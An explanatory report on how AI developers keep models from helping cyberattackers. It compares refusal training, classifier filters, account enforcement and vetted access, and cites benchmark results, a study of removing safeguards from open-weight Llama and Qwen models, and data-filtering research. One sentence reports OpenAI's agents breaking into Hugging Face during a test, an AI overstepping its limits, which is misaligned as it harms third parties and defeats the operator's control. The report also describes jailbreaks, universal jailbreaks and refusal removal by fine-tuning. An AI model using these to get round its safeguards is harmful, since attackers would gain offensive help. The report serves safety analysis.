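# Safety Training or Restricted Access: What Keeps AI Models from Helping Attackers

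## What stands between a model's offensive ability and someone who wants to misuse it?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do a growing share of a computer attacker's work. They can find vulnerabilities (flaws in software that let an outsider do something its makers did not intend) and write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unreported flaws and exploit them in many well-defended systems without human guidance, if it has the right tools. Yet someone with an ordinary account who asks for help breaking into a system will usually get a refusal.

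Developers can try to keep offensive ability out of a model, train the model to decline harmful requests, screen the traffic to and from it, ban people who misuse it, or reserve versions that refuse less for customers they have vetted. People disagree about which of these measures prevents the most misuse. The answer matters to defenders because they need much the same help from a model as attackers do.

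### One request and the controls it meets

A security team might ask a model for a working exploit for a flaw that the software's maker has already announced and patched, so that it can check whether its own servers are still vulnerable. A criminal might ask for the same exploit to break into companies that have not installed the patch. Both can use the same words, which makes this a dual-use request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models with Sol as the flagship, provides one example of how such requests are handled.

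The first control is the user's account, which sets their access tier. The tier determines which model answers and which later controls apply. Under restricted access, a developer gives a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to vetted users. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does it through Project Glasswing. Some vetted users get a reduced-refusal model, which the developer has trained or configured to decline fewer requests. The person in this example has an ordinary account and gets the ordinary model.

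The system-level filter around that model is a separate classifier that screens requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block an answer. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI runs two stages on every conversation. A fast classifier checks only whether the topic is cybersecurity or biological or chemical weapons, the two areas that worry OpenAI most. If it is, a second, slower model places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. On Sol and the cheaper Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that track patterns in the model's internal activations throughout its answer. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a further check examines the content, then either resumes the answer or ends it.

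Refusal training is a different mechanism, which changes the model's own parameters so that it declines or redirects harmful requests. OpenAI's policy allows GPT-5.6 to help with security education, debugging and human-led searches for flaws in code. It forbids malicious uses, such as developing advanced malware, and some high-risk research, such as chaining exploits together against someone else's live systems. A request for one exploit for one patched flaw falls somewhere between, and the answer may well depend on details such as whether the user names a target. OpenAI sets the filter to block more than the model has learned to refuse, including large-scale automated vulnerability research by users outside its vetted programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives penetration tests (trial attacks) on production systems as an example of what Sol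 will still decline for vetted users who have the filter switched off.

If the person gets an answer anyway, or keeps trying without getting one, the next safeguard is account enforcement, which means detecting misuse across a user's activity and warning, limiting or banning the account. A long run of attempts to chain exploits looks suspicious even though a single exploit request may look innocent. OpenAI can respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, a suspension or a ban. Business customers who serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest.

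This last control can also affect the earlier ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. This overlap between layers will matter for any attempt to say which of them is responsible for a refusal.

### Capability and willingness

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries and nothing makes it refuse. Its willingness is whether it does a task when asked. Safety training can change willingness without changing capability. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, states that current methods alter surface behaviour but leave the underlying abilities intact.

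So when a developer reports that its model does not help attackers, the statement could be any of these:

- The model cannot help, because it lacks the ability.
- The model will not help, although it could.
- The wrong people cannot reach a model that would help.

Different evidence refutes the claims that a model cannot help an attacker, that it will not, and that attackers cannot reach it. A single working exploit from the same model under looser settings disproves the first claim but not the second. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model past its safeguards, counts against the second. A criminal using a vetted user's stolen account disproves the third, even if the public model refuses everything it should.

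In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. It judged that even without safeguards, they were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. Those models lacked the ability because they had not yet acquired it, not because anyone had removed it.

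Few people now claim that training has removed the offensive ability from a leading model. The Frontier Model Forum describes methods that aim to remove it, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or trying to make a finished model "unlearn" it. But a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, and a modest amount of further training may restore what unlearning suppressed. Filtering out everything an attacker might use would also make the model much less useful to defenders. The Forum concludes that developers rely more on controls they apply after deployment.

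OpenAI grades cyber capability on two levels. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems, with no human involved. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

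OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. Severe harm here means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The boundary is less clear than this suggests, because OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains High partly in terms of working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which is close to Critical. The two levels differ mostly in breadth and autonomy.

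Before OpenAI releases a model rated High, it must have safeguards against misuse that meet a set standard. For Critical, the 2025 text contains no such standard, and OpenAI was to halt further development until it had written one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, two days before release. Between those dates, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the 2025 definitions may change. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

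A rating of this kind measures only capability, the first of the claims above. OpenAI notes that the Astra results it published alongside the Critical rating come from the settings for vetted users, and that the default product behaves differently. The rating does not describe what a stranger with an ordinary account can get, which is the subject of the other two claims.

### The alignment view and the access view

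The alignment view is that trained refusal already keeps deployed models from helping with harmful attacks. A good argument for this view is that refusal is part of the model, so it works in every product, at every step of a task, and without anyone knowing who the user is.

The length of a real attack also helps prevent misuse. OpenAI argues that serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so the effort required grows exponentially if the attacker needs a fresh jailbreak for each one. For example, an attacker with an independent 90% chance of getting past the refusal at each exchange has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9 to the 50th power) of getting through 50 exchanges without a refusal. Attackers can retry, so this makes misuse harder but not impossible. The argument fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, one attack that defeats a model's safeguards across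 nearly all prohibited requests in a domain. OpenAI therefore concentrates on finding universal jailbreaks and worries less about those that work for one task.

Hardly anyone appears to hold the alignment view about misuse without qualification. OpenAI comes closest. For Astra it put more effort into the model's own refusals, and it wrote in *Path to Astra* that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase". In its safety overview it called alignment the "primary lever". But both remarks concern models that take unauthorised actions on their own. Against malicious users, OpenAI describes refusal training as one of several layers of protection. The Frontier Model Forum leans slightly towards the alignment view, suggesting that models with stronger behavioural alignment might need fewer access restrictions.

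The access view is that limits on who can use a model, together with monitoring, are the main barrier to misuse. The best argument for it is that training a model on words can't teach it to tell the security team from the criminal in the example, because both sent the same words. They differ in who they are and what they are authorised to touch. If the model refuses both, the defender goes without help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. If the developer then builds a less restricted version for defenders, preventing misuse depends on controlling who gets it.

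Digital Trends interpreted OpenAI's strategy as increasingly controlling access and no longer expecting the model to refuse every dangerous request, in its coverage of how much more often the restricted model completes advanced requests than the public one. OpenAI's conduct gives this reading some support. In November 2026, it released a model for finding and exploiting flaws only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Alex Goller, a solution architect at the security company Illumio, took a related position in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, arguing that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". He was referring to limits on what an agent can touch inside a customer's network, not on who may open an account, but he also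 doubts that a model's guardrails are enough.

Astra is a problem for the access view because it is rated Critical and the public can use it. OpenAI does limit its most advanced cyber abilities to vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this will block some legitimate defensive work. But because anyone can use Astra, the limit can only consist of refusals and filters that stay on for unvetted users, and the access tier fails if they do. GPT-6 Cyber is a clearer example of restricted access because ordinary accounts cannot call it at all.

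OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection that reduce the company's dependence on any one of them, and it says that during research OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This position matches neither view. It is sensible engineering, but it doesn't establish which layer stops which attackers.

### A test for the operative control

One way to identify the operative control against a given attacker is to compare the harmful assistance the attacker gets with and without each control. H is the amount they get with every control in place, and H(without *c*) is the amount they would get if the developer switched off only control *c*. The difference, H(without *c*) − H, measures how much *c* reduces that assistance. The operative control is the one with the largest difference.

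Developers estimate these quantities largely through red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model and its safeguards so that the developer learns of failures before real attackers do. Many leading companies committed to the practice in July 2023, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used automated searches, four private firms and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The outside testers could see the filter's reasoning and verdicts as they worked, which a criminal cannot, so their findings are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how soon an attacker would find it. OpenAI also runs jailbreak tests on the model without its full set of filters. These tests measure refusal by itself, and measuring what refusal adds to the other safeguards requires testing the whole system.

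Switching off one control at a time can make each look minor, even when together they stop nearly every harmful request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal and the filter each stop 95 of every 100 harmful requests from a novice, and that they fail independently. With both running, one request in 400 gets through. With either one off, one in 20 gets through, a rise of less than five percentage points. With both off, every request gets through. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a prompt that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the filter. In biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers to make the two less likely to fail together.

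A skilled attacker might use the same system with a universal jailbreak that defeats the refusal every time but doesn't affect the filter. The filter would then stop all but one request in 20. Switching off the refusal would make no difference, while switching off the filter would let every request through. Only the filter protects against this attacker, even though the model and its training are the same as before.

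Removing access restrictions would make a very large difference if the developer has built a reduced-refusal version, because anyone could then use it. Both novices and experts would go straight to it, whatever the public model refuses. But removing the restrictions would change nothing if the developer never built such a version and never lets anyone switch the filters off. Much of the importance that the access view gives to vetting therefore comes from the developer's decision to make a reduced-refusal version for defenders.

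The measure should also leave out what the attacker could have done anyway. OpenAI's framework similarly tracks only harms that nobody could cause with existing tools and without a frontier model. An expert who could write an exploit in an afternoon saves only that time, while a novice may gain an attack that was out of reach. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 includes mid-tier states and criminal groups that are short of skills, staff or money, and moderately skilled individuals who launch the same attack against many poorly defended machines. A control could stop those individuals but barely hinder a state that has its own exploit writers.

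## Does safety training remove the ability to attack, or only the willingness?

A language model learns about software flaws long before it learns to refuse harmful requests. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text and code, including security manuals, bug reports and the source code of programs that attackers target. Developers then usually train it further on programming tasks, before most of the refusal training. The programming training makes it better at building software and, because the skills overlap so much, at breaking it.

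### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples. The developer collects harmful requests and pairs each one with the response it wants, such as a short refusal or an offer of safer help. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make each word of that response more likely after that request. The examples also need to include permitted requests with full answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse far too much. Some of the permitted requests should look dangerous on the surface, such as "How does ransomware spread?" or "Why does this program crash on long inputs?" From the whole set, the model learns a boundary between what to refuse and what to answer, which it then applies to requests that weren't in the examples.

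Preference training adds information about which of two responses is better. The model writes several responses to one request, and people or another model compare them. The graders prefer a refusal when the request is to break into a stranger's server, and an explanation when the request is to explain a patched flaw. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) names supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation as the kind of safeguards found in the open-weight models tested (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter).

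A newer method uses a written policy and suits models that reason in text before they answer. The developer gives the model the policy, has it work out whether a request falls under the rules, and rewards reasoning and answers that apply them correctly. The developer then trains the model to do the same without seeing the policy, so that its parameters encode the rules. This helps with unfamiliar requests, where a superficial resemblance to a training example could mislead the model. It also lets refusals depend on what the model infers about the user's purpose and target.

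### Why the knowledge can survive

All of these methods reward the act of refusing, and none of them directly rewards forgetting. The mathematics of reward training shows why the difference matters. In its usual form, the developer does not let the model pursue reward without limit. It subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

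Here x is the request, y is a response and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the response after training, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before training, and β sets how much drift costs. The probabilities that maximise this expression have a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

So training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose that the graders give a refusal a reward of 1 and any attempt at an exploit a reward of 0, and that β is 0.1. Each attempt then becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to a refusal. A model that used to attempt the exploit 99 times in 100 would now attempt it less than once in 200. But working and broken exploits earned the same reward, so their probabilities shrank by the same factor. If 30% of the model's attempts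 used to work, 30% of the few remaining attempts still work.

Real training only approximates this. A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so making one kind of answer less likely may also weaken related skills, and the formula can't predict by how much. But the formula does show that a developer can make refusals very reliable without training against the knowledge behind the refused answer. Only methods such as data filtering and unlearning target that knowledge.

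The same formula suggests that reversing refusal takes little training. If a developer swaps the rewards, the probabilities shift back. Teaching a model to write exploits it could never write before should take much more training.

### OpenAI's comparison of August 2026

OpenAI carried out roughly this reversal on its own flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It trained the model further to create GPT-5.6-Cyber, aiming to improve its performance on specialised tasks such as finding zero-day vulnerabilities and developing exploit chains, and to make it refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests. To measure the change in refusals, OpenAI created the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, a test of how often a model responds to requests involving exploit chains, bypassing authentication, privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine than the user should have) and other advanced scenarios.

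Sol with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5% of these requests. It completed 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the tier in which OpenAI removes the system-level filters for approved defenders. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. One of the published sample requests asks for a complete macOS program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without the filters.

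The figures for Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber fit into a two-by-two table:

| Share of advanced requests completed | Filters on | Filters off |
|---|---|---|
| Normal refusals (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Reduced refusals (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | not published | 95.0% |

The placement of the 95.0% figure is an inference. OpenAI says the Daybreak models run with reduced safeguards, and a working filter would presumably have stopped more than one request in 20, but OpenAI does not state outright that the filters were off for GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber is not in the table because OpenAI built it on a different model.

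Without filters, Sol's trained refusals stopped 98% of requests. Adding the filters raised that to 98.5%, stopping a quarter of the requests that had been getting through. The improvement may not mean much, because OpenAI does not give the number of requests. In a set of a few hundred, it would be one or two requests.

This is strong evidence for the alignment view. Someone who types these requests into Sol gets almost nothing, and the model's own training accounts for nearly all of the blocking. But the 95.0% is equally strong evidence for the access view, because the refusals almost disappeared after OpenAI trained the same model further. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* also describes the main change as one of compliance rather than raw intelligence. An attacker with access to the retrained version would not have to get past Sol's refusals.

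These readings are compatible because they concern different people. Sol's refusals constrain users who can only send it text, but not anyone who can retrain it, as OpenAI can with every model it makes.

The empty cell matters because it is the result needed to measure what refusal adds. The test at the end of the previous section requires running GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public filters. If it completed 5% of the requests, the filters could block nearly all of them alone, and Sol's refusals would be lowering the completion rate by only another 3.5 percentage points. If it completed 80%, losing the refusals would let most of the requests through. The published numbers show that refusal is sufficient to block almost all of these requests, but not whether it is necessary. OpenAI could presumably find out by running its existing test on this combination.

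### How far to trust the completion rate

OpenAI designed the test to show what its specialised model adds, so the requests presumably lean towards those that Sol should decline. The 1.5% is therefore not Sol's completion rate for cybersecurity work in general. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue for jobs such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, so Sol probably doesn't turn down 98% of their requests.

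The test is also internal. OpenAI published some sample requests but not the full set, and it did not explain how it decides whether a response completes a request. It ran each model at the highest reasoning level available to the public, so the rates at lower settings could differ.

A more basic limit is that the test measures whether the model answers, not whether the answer works, so an exploit that fails to run seems to count as much as one that succeeds. The requests are also direct, with no attacker who adapts and keeps trying after a refusal. Sol's 2.0% is best taken as a lower bound on what a determined person could get from it without filters. Adversarial testing would be needed to show how far above that bound a skilled attacker could go.

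Finally, GPT-5.6-Cyber differs from Sol in skill as well as willingness. The difference in skill probably has little effect on the completion rate, since even an unskilled model can respond to a request. But the extra training may have created some of Cyber's ability, so the 95.0% doesn't show that Sol already had that ability and OpenAI only made the model willing to use it. Finding out would require tests that score working exploits.

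### Added skill or added willingness?

Two public benchmarks test how well AI agents, meaning models that can run tools and commands in a series of steps, can exploit software vulnerabilities. *ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 tasks derived from real vulnerabilities in popular software. The agent gets the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. *ExploitBench* (2026) concentrates on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and grades agents on a scale of increasingly serious control over the software. Its grader runs each exploit several times with the program's memory arranged differently, so that an exploit can't pass by luck or by hard-coding one arrangement. OpenAI, which runs its own implementations of both benchmarks, considers ExploitBench harder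 because more of the software's defences stay on and the agent gets less information about the flaw.

OpenAI's results for the two models point in different directions:

| Test | What it scores | Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate | Responding to a direct request | 2.0% (filters off) | 95.0% |
| ExploitGym | Working exploit for a known flaw | 30.3% | 32.1% |
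| ExploitBench, 300 turns | Full exploit for a V8 flaw | Better | Worse |
| Internal zero-day test | Severity of new flaws and accuracy of the write-up | Worse | Better |
| Internal discovery and report test | Finding flaws and reporting them well | Better | Worse |

The specialised model is about 48 times as likely as unfiltered Sol to respond to an advanced request, but its ExploitGym score is only 1.8 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 6%. If OpenAI ran each of the 898 tasks once, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap could be partly or wholly noise.

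The two ExploitGym scores come from separate announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 30.3% for Sol without production safeguards, in a run without the benchmark's usual six-hour limit. It adds that the models are fast enough for the limit to matter little. The 32.1% comes from coverage of a later release, including Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The conditions were probably similar, because The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* lists the 32.1% beside a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, the same figure OpenAI published for Astra in September. If Sol declined any of the tasks, its score understates its skill and the real difference is even smaller.

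The ExploitBench result is harder to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had to create the ability. Sol did best in the standard setting of 300 turns and used fewer tokens, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. Sol ran on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, with which it also completed 2.0% of the advanced requests. So without its filters, the model turns down nearly every direct request for advanced offensive work, yet in a controlled test it builds exploits for one of the most carefully defended pieces of software in wide use. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and the prompts differ in more than one respect, but the result rules out the idea that Sol refuses because it can't do the work.

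Similar evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own testing system, Sol produced working exploits for 166 kernel vulnerabilities.

GPT-5.6-Cyber gained some skill. It beat Sol on the internal test in which a model searches current open-source software for new flaws and has to show the worst that an attacker could do with them. OpenAI concluded that it had improved on some specialised tasks it was directly trained on, but not by enough to reach the Critical level. It did worse than Sol on the discovery and report test, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed reports. These results suggest that the extra training slightly raised skill in some areas and slightly lowered it in others, but greatly changed willingness.

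The models before and after GPT-5.6-Cyber fit that description less well. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. OpenAI has since changed its implementation of the benchmark, so these scores can't be compared with later ones, but a gap of more than 13 points within one generation is large. Some of the gap may come from a difference in skill and some from tasks that GPT-5.5 refused to attempt, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

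GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised version of Astra, offers better evidence of added skill. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against Astra's 42.4%. On a new test of web applications, it found 40.3% of the existing flaws, against 32% for Astra. Help Net Security also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed Astra on most tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing. Refusals can't explain the gap on those attempted tasks, so it reflects a difference in skill.

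Another test, RemoteExploitBench, compared the two models without that restriction. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber's only failure was an exploit that it couldn't get to work remotely, which implies a set of about 20 tasks. Because Astra refused every task, its score of zero doesn't show whether it can attack a remote system.

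For this reason, evaluators who want to measure capability first try to keep the model from refusing. OpenAI does this with competitors' models too. The ExploitGym scores it lists for Anthropic's Fable models come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

### The same model with its safeguards removed

OpenAI's specialised models always combine two changes, and outsiders can't inspect either of them. Open-weight models allow a cleaner experiment, because a researcher can weaken the refusals without trying to add offensive skill, and test the model before and after.

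Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI did this in July 2025 with models from Meta's Llama-3 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They wanted to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability, a model's capacity to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

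The researchers measured willingness and knowledge separately. For willingness, they had an AI model write open-ended harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, then used a safety classifier to discard the harmless ones. This left 516 questions on cyberattacks. An automated grader judged whether each response complied or refused. For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that includes a cybersecurity part. Its questions are generally benign, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also scored whichever option (A, B, C or D) the model gave the highest probability, rather than its written answer, so they could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused.

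Effective dangerous capability is then accuracy multiplied by the compliance rate. The table gives the cybersecurity results for Llama models before and after one form of safeguard removal that the researchers applied at every model size. The products are calculated from their published rates.

| Llama model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Product, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
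| 1 billion parameters | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.03 → 0.60 | 0.01 → 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.20 |
| 8 billion | 0.46 → 0.44 | 0.01 → 0.80 | under 0.01 → 0.35 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.46 |
| 405 billion | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0.05 → 0.87 | 0.03 → 0.54 |

Accuracy barely changes in any row, while compliance rises from almost nothing to a majority of requests in most rows. This is close to what the reward formula predicts. Before the researchers removed its safeguards, the largest model refused 95% of the harmful cyber questions, even though it had as much knowledge of the subject then as it did afterwards.

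Differences between the original models support the same conclusion, with no removal involved, because models with nearly equal knowledge can vary a great deal in willingness. On biology, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.83 for accuracy and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, but the smaller model complied with 39% of harmful biology questions and the larger with 3%.

The larger Qwen models behaved like the Llama models, but refused less often to begin with. Those with 7 billion parameters or more complied with about 21% of the cyber questions as released. The most compliant altered versions answered 99% or more, with accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. The smallest Qwen complied with 73% from the start, so there was little refusal to remove.

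Removing refusals could still have damaged the models in ways that multiple-choice questions don't detect. To check, the researchers graded the models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. For the versions in the table, answer quality fell from 0.80 to 0.58 for the smallest Llama but only from 0.97 to 0.92 for the largest. Other altered versions lost almost nothing. An attacker would not necessarily have to accept a much worse model to get a compliant one, at least at the larger sizes.

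For the Llama models in the table, the safety gap grows from about 0.20 at 1 billion parameters to 0.51 at 405 billion. These numbers probably understate the effect of size in one way, because random guessing on four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so much of the small model's 0.35 is luck. With the guesses subtracted, the gap grows from roughly 0.08 to 0.40, a fivefold increase. The numbers probably also overstate the effect, because some of the growth comes from compliance after removal, which was higher in the larger models. That may reflect how thoroughly the removal procedure worked at each size rather than how dangerous the models are.

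The study has clear limits as evidence about attacks. A model that picks the right answer about network security may not be able to write an exploit. The researchers multiply a knowledge score from benign questions by a compliance score from harmful ones, and they acknowledge that the result will be too high if models answer harmful questions less well. They would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert-checked answers, but they knew of no such set, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They tested only two model families, both from 2024, with fairly light safeguards. A model with tamper-resistant defences might behave differently, although they cite later work that found such defences relatively brittle.

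The finding about size has held up better than one might expect, given the age of the models. The released versions of the larger Llama models did not look much more dangerous than the smaller ones, because the larger models knew more but also refused more. Testing those versions would have missed most of the increase in what the models could do.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI strengthened Astra's refusals, and the version it launched in September would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. Yet without production safeguards, Astra scored higher than Sol on both ExploitGym (42.4%, up from 30.3%) and ExploitBench (100%, up from 78.5%). Because the models might have seen old vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 V8 flaws from the previous three months.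 Astra exploited 39.0% of them, while Sol exploited 5.5% under the standard turn limit and 11.5% with looser limits. Sol's high score on ExploitBench may therefore overstate what it could do with an unfamiliar flaw.

Outside evaluators found the same growth in ability. Irregular, a firm that tests models on offensive tasks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that average success on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported results from a simulated company network that it had expected no model released that year to break into. It tested versions without the cyber guardrails of the public products. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Astra solved every run it finished, and Sol failed every attempt. Since those guardrails were absent, Sol seems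 to have failed because it lacked the ability, and Astra succeeded even though OpenAI had trained it to refuse more.

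## Could training take the ability itself away?

Refusal training leaves most of a model's dangerous knowledge in place. To get rid of that knowledge, a developer has to keep it out of the initial training data or damage it afterwards. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge isn't enough by itself to confirm that this worked, because a model with suppressed knowledge can score as badly as a model with none. Researchers therefore train the model a little further and see how fast the score recovers. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed recovers it quickly, while one that never had it must learn the subject almost from the beginning.

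### Leaving dangerous material out of the data

The best controlled experiment on data filtering concerns biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read). The models in the main comparison had the same design and differed only in their training documents.

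To build the filter, the researchers had another language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents in the final stage, which cut the share removed there to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

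O'Brien and colleagues measured success with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the question set whose cybersecurity part the FAR.AI study used. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% of that test right, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a harder version that is scored by the probability the model gives each answer, without showing the model the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but their scores still reflected some knowledge or guesswork. Filtering caused no overall loss on general tests of common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside the filtered area.

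The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to learning the missing knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text from the filtered subject. Earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps, and often much sooner.

This is a large improvement, but the standard was low. The further training took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The relatively harmless proxy datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and material on real weapons would need rarer expertise.

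Someone can get around filtering without retraining the model by supplying the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. When they supplied the abstract, the filtered models answered well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, also notes that a model may get from a search tool what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often find the material without the model.

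They also see a use for this weakness in models that run on a developer's own servers. The developer could filter the training data, then connect a library of dual-use material only for vetted users. Other users would get a model that lacks the knowledge, so a jailbreak would reveal less. Because vetted users would have the same model, the developer would not need to build a separate version that refuses less, like the OpenAI cyber models for which access limits are so important. This applies at least in subjects where the danger lies in facts that a library can hold.

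### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents is wasteful and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. In one variant, the model reads medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them, and in the other, it sees only placeholders in their place.

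The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. An AI judge rated their answers to common health questions about a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much computing power the filter wastes for someone who wants a model with medical ability. They calculated the slowdown by dividing the computing power used to train the filtered model by the smaller amount needed to train an unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold when they filtered documents and over 7,000-fold when they replaced tokens with placeholders.

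The slowdown grew with model size, and a simple calculation shows why it can. Suppose that the unfiltered model's prediction error falls as A · C^(−a) and the filtered model's as B · C^(−b), where b is smaller than a because the filtered model learns medicine more slowly. Setting the two errors equal gives

C/C′ = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

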